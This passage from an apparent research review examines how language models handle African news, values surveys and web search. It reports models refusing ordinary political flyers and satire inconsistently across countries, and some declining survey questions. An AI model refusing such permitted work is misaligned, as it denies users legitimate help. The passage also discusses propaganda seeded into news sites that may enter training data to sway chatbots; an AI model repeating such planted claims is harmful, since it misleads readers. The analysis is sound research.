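| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% | 2.8% |
| Somali | 1.9% | 63.6% | 1.2% |
| Swahili | 4.7% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Chichewa | 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

In Hausa and Swahili, nearly all the state and public media text comes from independent outlets. These must be mostly foreign, because Li and colleagues class all the Nigerian, Kenyan and Tanzanian outlets in their data as controlled. They are probably broadcasters such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle, which publish in both languages. Where local media are weak, foreign public broadcasters can therefore supply much more of the text than the national government does. If these broadcasters closed their Hausa services or blocked crawlers, models would lose much of the professionally edited Hausa news available to them.

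Amharic fits the proposed mechanism better. Most of its speakers live in Ethiopia, and state-controlled outlets supply nearly 3 per cent of Amharic pages. Their share of pages about politics is probably higher, as it was in Chinese. No one appears to have compared models' answers about the Ethiopian government in Amharic and English, although the test would need only a few hundred questions and some Amharic-speaking judges.

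African governments also publish relatively little in English. Zimbabwe's state outlets have 508,000 English pages in the dataset, Ghana's 386,000, Uganda's 293,000 and Nigeria's 282,000. Sub-Saharan Africa excluding South Africa has about 2.3 million, roughly as many as China and little more than a quarter of Russia's 8.3 million. South Africa has 3.75 million, but the dataset includes the commercial news site IOL, so these figures are not limited to government outlets. Chad, Mali and the Central African Republic are missing. Li and colleagues required at least 10,000 pages per country, and state broadcasters that mainly use radio would produce far fewer.

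### Russian and Chinese material in African news

Foreign governments can reach African readers through African newsrooms, and the material they place there may then enter a training corpus. Brown (2025), in *The bear and the bot farm*, describes a Russian propaganda effort that draws on existing hostility to Europe, particularly France, and has gained Russia the most in Burkina Faso, Mali and the Central African Republic. Peruchon and Layan (2026), in *Propaganda machine*, report that a Russian network known as the Company spent 7.3 million euros on media campaigns on three continents in ten months of 2024. The network first tried its methods in the Central African Republic, where it paid the journalist Ephrem Yalike $50 an article. Three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary, so such influence can be very cheap where newsrooms are poor.

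A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, an invented academic, according to *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*. Code for Africa, a group that traces disinformation, investigated the case and confirmed 42 of these articles, which had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Forty-five of the 77 appearances were on platforms linked to Independent Media, the South African company that owns IOL. *Vanguard* had itself published some of the articles and later removed them.

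Chinese material has reached African newsrooms in a similar way. Kenya's Capital FM published opinion pieces under the name Yi Fan, a pro-China commentator whom investigators exposed as fictitious in 2023.

Some of these articles may be in training data, since FineWeb contains pages from IOL, but nobody appears to have checked. They would make up a tiny share of any corpus but could matter more on narrow subjects. One Godsin article said that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. Independent Media retracted it, but the story had already spread to a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers and a large Nigerian forum. A model could learn the claim from these copies even if its training data included neither the original nor the retraction.

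The closest evidence on model answers comes from outside Africa. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 English prompts based on Kremlin claims, from computers in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent repeated a false claim and 8 per cent cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used its links to support a false claim. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and counted some answers as repeating the claims when they had identified them as disinformation.

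Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to prompts about details the mainstream press had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a lack of credible reporting, a "data void", and not a deliberate Russian effort to manipulate chatbots. The results do not distinguish well between the two explanations, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would also choose subjects nobody else had covered. All the answers also come from only 13 prompts, so the sample is more limited than the number of answers suggests.

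If data voids are the cause, chatbots may be more vulnerable on African subjects, because more of these subjects lack credible reporting. This is an inference, and no study appears to have shown that Russian or Chinese material in African news has changed a model's answers. Waight and colleagues found that models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with less press freedom than in English, but the only African language they tested was Afrikaans. The Godsin articles would make a good test because investigators know their wording and dates. Researchers could ask models released before and after publication about the articles' claims, or give models the first half of distinctive sentences and see whether they reproduce the rest.

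## Whose values the models express

Language models also produce opinions on matters that state media rarely write about, such as how important God should be in a person's life or whether a woman should keep working after she marries. To measure skew in these opinions, researchers give a model a survey that people in many countries have answered and calculate how far its answers are from each country's. By this measure, models' answers are closer to Americans' than to Egyptians'. News may be one cause, but no study appears to have isolated its effect.

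### Turning survey answers into a distance

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. Its latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries, only a few of them in Africa, with more than 1,000 people in each. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models give a percentage for each answer option and compared these percentages with each country's sample. For a single question,

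alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of places that answers must move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a question asks whether adult children should obey their parents, and a country's sample and two models answer as follows:

| | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Alignment with the country |
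|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's sample | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.85 |

To match the country, 30 per cent of Model A's answers must move two places, from "disagree" to "agree". W is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70. For Model B, 30 per cent must move only one place, so W is 0.3 and the alignment is 0.85.

Some studies make the model choose a single option. A model that answers "agree" here scores only 0.65, even though that is the country's most common answer, because half the sample answered differently. Scores from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable. A higher score is also not always better, since a model can raise its score by endorsing a prejudice that most of a sample holds.

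### What the default answers resemble

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked their Claude model questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's, but the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably move the answers towards those of people who speak these languages.

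Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found that GPT resembled a country's people less the more culturally distant the country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map scores societies on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, using ten survey indicators such as trust, national pride and the importance of God (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When Tao and colleagues told the newer models to answer as an average person from a given country, their answers moved closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

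Newer models lean in a similar way. In the tests by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, for which they give the most detail, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.786 for Egypt. It was therefore about twice as far from Egyptian opinion as from American opinion.

A country can score low because its people's opinions are unusual. To allow for this, Liu, Kaneko and Chu also measured how close each country's opinions were to the average of all the samples. DeepSeek-R1 was closer than this average to some rich countries but further from most other countries, including Egypt and Libya. Mongolia scored surprisingly high for a country with so little text online, but this may only mean that Mongolians hold fairly typical views, since the average was even closer to Mongolian opinion than the model was.

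### Answering like Kenyans and predicting what Kenyans say

A model can accurately state what most Kenyans think and still give default answers that are far from Kenyan opinion. The default answers matter when a Kenyan asks for advice, while accuracy about Kenyan opinion matters when a company or an aid agency uses a model in place of a survey.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested the two separately on current models. They chose 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. They first asked each question in English without naming a country, then changed the prompt in four ways. The table shows how far each change moved the model's answers towards the matching human sample, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved away.

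| Model | Local language, no country named | User says "I am from" the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so the largest improvement removed only about a fifth of the distance. Some distance would remain however well the models did, because they had to choose a single option. Gemini also declined to answer many questions, particularly in Arabic, and its prediction score covers only 79 per cent of the questions.

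Predictions improved most for countries whose people differ clearly from the English default, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and Kenya. The average improvement across Egypt, Jordan and Morocco ranged from 0.036 for Claude to 0.121 for Gemini. GPT-5.4's predictions for Britain improved by only 0.010, presumably because its default answers needed less correction.

The models were much better at predicting religious belief than trust in institutions or views on corruption and the fairness of elections. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arab countries far above the world average for religiosity, and China, Canada and Britain far below it. But it predicted that Moroccans would be less optimistic than average about science and technology, when they are slightly more optimistic. The models seem to have learned the best-known contrasts between countries but few of the subtler ones.

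Studies disagree about whether asking in the local language helps. Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that it improved alignment in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons across ten countries. The improvement was small. Averaged over eight models, asking in Chinese raised alignment for China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised it for Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. Such a small shift could easily disappear when a model must pick one option, since raising an answer's probability from 40 to 45 per cent may not change which one it picks. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compared 16 languages on 14 political topics, found that the gap between two languages could narrow or reverse from one topic to the next, so a language doesn't give a model one fixed political lean. Wedgwood and colleagues questioned the models about Kenya in English,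 so their results do not show what would happen in Swahili.

The largest gap reported for an African country is Nigeria's, in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Three models were given ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and two other models rated their advice from 1 (putting the family or group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the ten countries studied, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria.

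The Nigerian figure is unreliable. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. One of the three versions of each prompt used the country's language without naming the country. For Nigeria that language was English, so a third of the "Nigerian" answers came from prompts with nothing to indicate Nigeria. The survey codes also look wrong. Jeripity Venkata compares advice about women's careers with question 75, which the study treats as a question about gender roles, but Wedgwood and colleagues list it under trust in institutions. If their list is right, the study compared advice on one subject with opinions on another.

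In the *Alignment Debt* survey, 51.9 per cent of 385 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria reported a cultural or linguistic mismatch. This category includes misheard accents and trouble with mixed languages as well as Western social norms, so the share who objected to a model's values was probably lower.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides evidence against replacing surveys with language models. The researchers gave four models the age, sex, education, country and settlement type of real World Values Survey respondents in 63 countries and asked how each person had answered. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, but their predictions for individuals were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple table of the most common answer among similar people. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. In a parallel test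 on American data, political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's predictions. Larger models did not exaggerate less.

The table of common answers came from the survey itself, so it is available only where someone has done the interviews. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model's guess is useless for a country with no survey. For Africa, Afrobarometer offers better data for testing this than the World Values Survey does. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict human behaviour, includes 213 questions from Afrobarometer's ninth round, which covered 39 countries. Researchers could use the same questions to compare models' default answers with African opinion, but no such study seems to exist for current models.

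### Answers that depend on the order of the options

The main objection to this work is that models may not have stable opinions to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, showed that models' survey answers change with the order and labels of the options. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that once researchers correct for this, answers to political surveys can become statistically random.

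A model that answers at random can still appear more aligned with some countries than with others. Suppose it gives "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" equal probability. In one country, 40 per cent of people agree, 30 per cent are unsure and 30 per cent disagree. In another, the figures are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The model's alignment is 0.95 with the first country and about 0.63 with the second, only because opinion in the first is more evenly divided. This could explain some of Egypt's low score if Egyptians agree with one another more than Americans do, for instance about religion.

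Researchers who defend the method reply that careful prompts, calibration and more training can bring a model's answers close to those of real groups. They can also shuffle the options, reword the questions and average the results. This removes a preference for the first option but cannot supply an opinion if the model has none.

The prediction results are harder to dismiss as noise. In all 13 countries, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better when asked for a prediction than when asked to answer as a local. If each country's result were an independent coin toss, each model would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing this. The results are not independent, because the questions were the same in every country and a general move towards middle options could improve many scores at once. But such a move could not have placed Jordan above the world average for religiosity and China below it. The objection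 therefore weakens claims about a model's default values much more than claims about what it can predict.

### Where the lean might come from

Post-training is one plausible source of the values models express, because it uses raters and written principles. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's individualist advice comes partly from the principles Anthropic wrote for it, which stress personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4's advice was just as individualist, so any such cause would have to be common to Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also mention raters as an influence but don't test this. The obvious test is to compare a model's survey answers before and after post-training.

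The dominance of English is another possible explanation. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well, yet its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. This suggests that text common to many models matters more for these questions than where the developer is based. DeepSeek did favour China in its political answers, which does not fit this pattern, but developers have much more reason to control what a model writes about a government than what it writes about child obedience.

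*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that even regional models lack cultural alignment, which suggests that a lack of local text may not be the main cause. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a model built for Arabic, and found that its predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were slightly further from local opinion than the English default was. Jais's size may explain this, since it is much smaller than the leading models, but more Arabic text evidently does not guarantee answers closer to Arab opinion.

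News is one of many kinds of text that could explain the values models express. An advice forum, a sermon or a novel probably reveals more about what people expect of a daughter-in-law than a news report does. Local news should matter more for opinions about courts, elections and corruption, the subjects on which models predicted worst. But Qwen had the same difficulty with Britain, Canada and the United States, where political news is plentiful, so a shortage of local news may not be the cause. Waight and colleagues showed that training on Chinese newspaper articles changes a model's answers about China's government. No one appears to have run a similar experiment on family, religion or trust, so it is unknown how much a shortage of news contributes to the skew in models' values.

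### Chatbots on African politics

In August 2026, African technology sites reported a warning from AI governance experts that chatbots treat the continent's politics inconsistently (Whitehead, 2026, *Inconsistent AI Chatbot Responses on African Politics Risk Eroding Trust*; ITWeb Africa, *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*). The experts were responding to a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), did not test any African country.

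In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent English prompts to ten models from an Australian internet address. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising leaders (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). When it asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or government, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent about the second.

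The inconsistency is clearest within individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and refused to write one against Xi Jinping in all five. It also refused most requests about Turkey's president, once adding that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Its refusal rates for the two groups were 59 and 16 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Some of the study's figures for other models conflict, apparently because labels were swapped in a table on Taiwan, so the wide range of refusal rates is more reliable than the exact rate for each model.

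The Oversight Board writes that it cannot determine the cause. Experts quoted by ITWeb Africa point to too little online text about events such as Ethiopia's Tigray conflict, safety rules based on Western ideas of harmful content, and companies' fear of regulators, such as those behind Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter. A shortage of text is a poor explanation for the refusals the study measured, since journalists write a great deal about China and Turkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, even though Taiwan has a free press and does not punish such criticism. Post-training that teaches a model to avoid sensitive subjects would better explain these refusals. The models also differed greatly in how often they refused to give any political opinion, which the Oversight Board attributes largely to developers' choices.

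Existing tests on African politics mostly measure accuracy. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025) tested five chatbots with 14 questions in French and Wolof about Senegal's legislative elections of November 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude did fairly well, Copilot and Gemini often gave vague or outdated answers, and the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini made the most errors. None of the chatbots took account of recent political developments. Fourteen questions about one election are too few to compare the chatbots precisely, and all the models are now old.

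In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts rate eight chatbots on sensitive subjects in 15 countries. Egypt, the only African country included, tied with Brazil for the highest factual score, at 4.38 out of 5. The chatbots described in detail how Egyptian police entrap and arrest gay people. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this detail to decades of human rights reports and international coverage. Yet in the World Values Survey comparison, Egyptian answers were among the furthest from DeepSeek-R1's. Extensive foreign reporting can evidently help a model describe a country's politics accurately without making the model's own answers resemble its residents' opinions.

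## What happens when a model searches the web for news

Web search nearly closed the gap between rich and poor countries in the World Bank test by Moayeri and colleagues, because the figures were online and easy to find. News is harder to find because the model must pick out one particular report, often only a few hours old, from many pages on the same subject.

### From the question to the answer

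An AI search system typically rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries, looks for matching pages in an index of the web, ranks them, selects a few and summarises those in its answer. Each of these steps can compensate for facts missing from the model's weights, or repeat the imbalance in its training data.

A model that rewrites a question as a search query still depends on what it learned in training. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *The silicon gaze*, tested two systems that searched for every question and two in which the model decided whether to search. Suppose someone in Bangui asks in French how many people died in the invented Bambari flood. If the model writes its query in English, the search will favour English pages and may miss the French paragraph on Radio Ndeke Luka's website. If the model has not learned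 the names of the town's districts, it cannot add them to the query. Gaps in what a model learned in training may therefore make its searches worse too, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

Most models do not have a search index of their own, so they send their queries to a search engine. The engine's index includes pages newer than the model's training data, but it also reflects who publishes on the web. Kerche and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States and Europe account for more than 78 per cent of registered domains. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of research on searching across languages, reports that Google also does worse when the query and the pages are in different languages.

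Ranking tends to favour outlets that are already prominent, because search engines treat popularity as a sign of authority. Kerche and colleagues cite a study of Google News front pages in which domestic outlets supplied 88.9 per cent of the content in Brazil, 78.3 per cent in Mexico and 63 per cent in Colombia. The model then selects from the ranked pages, and may skip paywalled pages or favour sites its developer trusts. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, summarises an audit of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. English-language British and American sources dominated its answers in every language the auditors tried.

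Search helps most reliably at the summarising step, provided the model has the right page. When Coelho and colleagues gave models the relevant article, the models were almost equally accurate for every region. Language still matters a little. In an experiment that Kerche and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 61.6 per cent of questions about recent news when researchers had translated the documents into English, and 57.6 per cent when the documents stayed in their original languages. Search can also import stereotypes from the web. Another study that Kerche and colleagues cite found that Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate on questions about local cultures but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers.

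### Six chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested all five steps together. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, a program collected the top stories from six regional BBC News services. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's stories, in that service's language, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as a date, a figure or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots answered with web search switched on, usually within 24 hours of the story's publication. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

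| Model | US & Canada (English) | Afrique (French) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
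| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

BBC Afrique, which serves French-speaking Africa, averaged only 2.4 points below the North American average, a gap that chance could produce with 350 questions per service. When Almeida and colleagues asked models to answer questions about events from memory, the gap between the United States and countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo reached 41 points. The figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and question formats, but they suggest that search removes most of the African gap when a well-funded outlet that is easy to find online has covered the story in a widely used language.

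The chatbots mostly answered the BBC Afrique questions without citing the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude never, yet Claude got 90.6 per cent of the Afrique questions right. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the difference in citations largely to the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, which some companies respect more than others. The chatbots must usually have found the same facts on other sites. News agencies and other outlets presumably also report the stories that BBC Afrique puts among its top fifteen. The high score therefore depends on all the available coverage of those events.

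Suzgun and colleagues describe their design as a best case and expect lower accuracy for less prominent outlets. The Afrique stories were also not all local news, and one question was about Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida in the nineteenth century.

The answer options also raised the scores. On the North American questions, the models got 51 to 61 per cent right with search switched off, above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 71 per cent, and GPT-5 lost 32 points on the Arabic questions. The check used only 25 questions per service, too few to show whether the gap for Africa widens without options.

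Real users also get details wrong, and someone who half remembers a radio bulletin could easily include a false detail in a question. When the researchers put a false detail into North American questions, the accuracy of four models fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Where few outlets have covered an event, the search may return nothing that corrects the mistake.

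### Finding the wrong page

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 per cent of them, the chatbot had found no relevant page or too little information. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Together these retrieval problems caused 71.5 per cent of the errors, while misreading the right page caused only 3.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning. However, the model itself writes the queries and selects the pages, so search and reasoning are not fully separate.

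A question about Morocco shows how an answer can come from the wrong report. BBC Arabic had reported that the authorities evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. GPT-5 instead found a Ukrainian news site and an English-language site on North Africa that both gave the figure as 50,000, perhaps from an earlier stage of the flood. Since 50,000 was not among the options, it chose 10,000.

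Some of these errors are disagreements between sources. On the question about Ndiaye, BBC Afrique reported that the land grant she administered from 1813 covered 2.02 hectares (five acres). Grok 4 reasoned in English, consulted no French source and answered 141 hectares. It had found the five-acre grant but chose a second one of 350 acres (141 hectares), which she received after defending Spanish interests in a rebellion. The test counts only the BBC's figure as correct, so a chatbot that relies on a different but reputable source is marked wrong. This kind of error made up 39.5 per cent of the mistakes on Afrique questions, the highest share of any service. The finding that retrieval causes most errors is solid, but the error count partly reflects how often other sources differ from the BBC.

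### The Hindi gap

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Their average Hindi score was 79.3 per cent, almost ten points below the next lowest service, and Hindi accounted for about 29 per cent of all errors but only a sixth of the questions. The use of a language other than English does not fully explain the gap, since scores in Arabic, Russian and Turkish were close to those in English. A shortage of journalism is not a plausible cause either, because India has a large Hindi-language news industry.

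The problem seems to arise during the search. Without search, the models answered close to 60 per cent of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same share as for the North American questions. Search raised GPT-5's score by 31 points on the North American questions but by only 15 on the Hindi ones. Suzgun and colleagues also say that the models write fluent Hindi and reason competently in it.

The researchers' explanation is that the systems answer Hindi questions using English pages. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English-language sources put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent, and GPT-5 answered 10 per cent. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, with 3.1 per cent of citations, followed by 2.2 per cent for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi outlet. Those shares are small and close together, and Hindi news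 is divided among many outlets, so they do not show that the systems cited English pages more often than Hindi ones overall. Chatbots from four companies made similar substitutions, which is better evidence for the explanation.

These systems find Indian journalism easily enough when it is in English. In Yang's data on real users' questions from early 2025, Google's models cited the domain of *The Times of India* more than any other news domain. *Hindustan Times*, *Mint* and *The Hindu* were also in the top twenty, and all four publish mainly in English. The volume of reporting a country produces is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot will find, since the pages also have to be in a language and script that the search index handles well.

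Other factors probably widened the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more stories about education, transport and local events, topics on which the chatbots did worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and a search engine might return more Hindi pages to someone in India. They suggest poor indexing of the Devanagari script and inconsistent spelling of names as further causes, but they could not inspect the search systems to check.

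The problem seen in Hindi may be worse in African languages, which have even less text online. The Afrique questions were all in French, so they did not test this. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, included Twi, a language of Ghana. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources for questions in English but 4.3 for the same questions in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had no sources. Perplexity gave between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so not every chatbot shows this drop. In Twi and Nepali, only 3.3 per cent of citations went to sites with a national web address, compared with 38 per cent in Japanese and Spanish. The comparison used only three questions, and news may differ from health advice. Still, a chatbot that finds no Twi pages about anxiety is unlikely to do much better when asked in Twi about a council meeting in Kumasi.

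### Domestic news in Latin America

A correct answer about Peru may come entirely from American newspapers. To find out how often local outlets appear, Kerche and colleagues measured the domestic source share, the proportion of news outlets behind an answer that are based in the country asked about. They calculated it for each answer and then took the average. They also measured how much a system relies on the same few outlets:

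effective number of outlets = 1 / (probability that outlets drawn at random from two different answers are the same)

A system can have a high domestic source share but very little variety in its sources. Suppose it cites one outlet in each answer about Peru, using Reuters in half its answers and each of five Peruvian newspapers in a tenth. The domestic source share is 50 per cent. The probability that two answers cite the same outlet is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, so the effective number of outlets is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, although the system uses six. If it switched to a single Peruvian newspaper for every answer, the domestic share would rise to 100 per cent and the effective number would fall to 1.

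The researchers took 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries from GDELT, all from late April and May 2025, and turned each into a question. They sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests in all. They varied the language and the apparent location of the user to represent four kinds of people: a "local" in the country concerned using its main language, a "tourist" there using English, a "diaspora" user in the United States using the country's language, and a "foreigner" in the United States using English.

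For local users, an average of 41.3 per cent of the news that search engines returned was domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. The table shows the difference between each model's domestic source share and the search engines' average, in percentage points.

| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
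| Diaspora | +1.5 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +5.9 | +1.0 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | +3.4 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Local users, the people most likely to want local reporting, were the only group for whom every model reduced it. For other groups, some models reduced it and others increased it. Most of the dominance of foreign news was already present in ordinary search, where almost 59 per cent of the news for local users came from abroad. Kerche and colleagues conclude that models reproduce this imbalance and sometimes amplify it, which fits the results for local users.

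The 41.3 per cent figure does not by itself measure failure, because some of the events happened partly or wholly outside Latin America. One question filed under Venezuela was about the Trump administration's attempt to end legal protection for Venezuelan migrants, for which American newspapers are an obvious source. One filed under Mexico was about a festival weekend in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest. Such questions lower the domestic share for every system, so they do not explain why the models had less domestic news than the search engines, which received the same questions.

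The share of domestic news returned to local users varied widely between countries. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where every system returned more than 50 per cent domestic news. The share was generally higher in countries with more websites under their own domain, such as .br, which is consistent with the view that search indexes reflect how much each country publishes online. The share also varied by search engine. In Peru, the domestic shares from Google and the other engines differed by more than 20 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than Google did.

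The study's title states that language models use less diverse news than search engines. This was clearly true for foreigners asking in English about a single country, for whom the effective number of outlets was between 80 and 87 with search engines and between 12 and 45 with models. The results for local users were mixed. Grok (42) and Claude (29) were above Google (24) but below Yahoo (45) and Bing (54), while Perplexity (18) and GPT-4o mini (16) were below all three search engines. Someone in Bogotá who switched from Google to Grok would have seen a wider range of outlets but a smaller share of Colombian ones.

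These are older and mostly small models, and newer ones may search more thoroughly. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers could see only the sources it cited, whereas for the other models they counted every page retrieved. No one appears to have repeated the study for Africa, although GDELT also covers African countries and the method is inexpensive.

### Who explains African crises

The closest African equivalent covers humanitarian questions. In African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026), Ochiel describes asking ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about conflict, hunger, displacement and similar subjects in ten countries. Of the 1,083 verifiable citations, 5.5 per cent were to organisations based in the country concerned and 68.8 per cent were to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. Five organisations or groups of UN publications,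 led by the children's agency UNICEF, accounted for 40.3 per cent.

Kenya supplied 31 of the 60 local citations, and the other nine countries supplied 29 between them. Among 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ochiel found none from a Congolese organisation. Sudan also had no local citations, and Somalia had one. Kenya's lead may come partly from its use of English and from the many humanitarian organisations with regional offices in Nairobi, in which case some of the Kenyan sources counted as local may be less local than the label suggests.

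Local sources also rarely appeared without international ones. Ochiel's follow-up, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), reports that 28 of the 33 answers that cited a local organisation also cited a UN source.

Ochiel asked every question for the index in English, which puts French, Portuguese and Arabic sources at a disadvantage, and could not recover all the sources some systems had used. Results were similar for ChatGPT, whose sources were available for all 90 of its questions, with 7.2 per cent local and 70.9 per cent multilateral citations. The choice of subject is a bigger limit, because UN agencies collect and publish many of the figures on displacement and hunger and would be prominent in any good answer about them. A question about a Congolese election or a court case might give a very different result.

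The 5.5 per cent is also not comparable with the Latin American domestic source share, because Ochiel counted organisations of all kinds and Kerche and colleagues counted only news outlets. Ochiel did not send the same questions to an ordinary search engine. The index shows that local organisations hardly appear in these answers, but not how far this is due to a lack of online reports, poor indexing or the chatbots' selection of sources.

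### A few outlets take most citations

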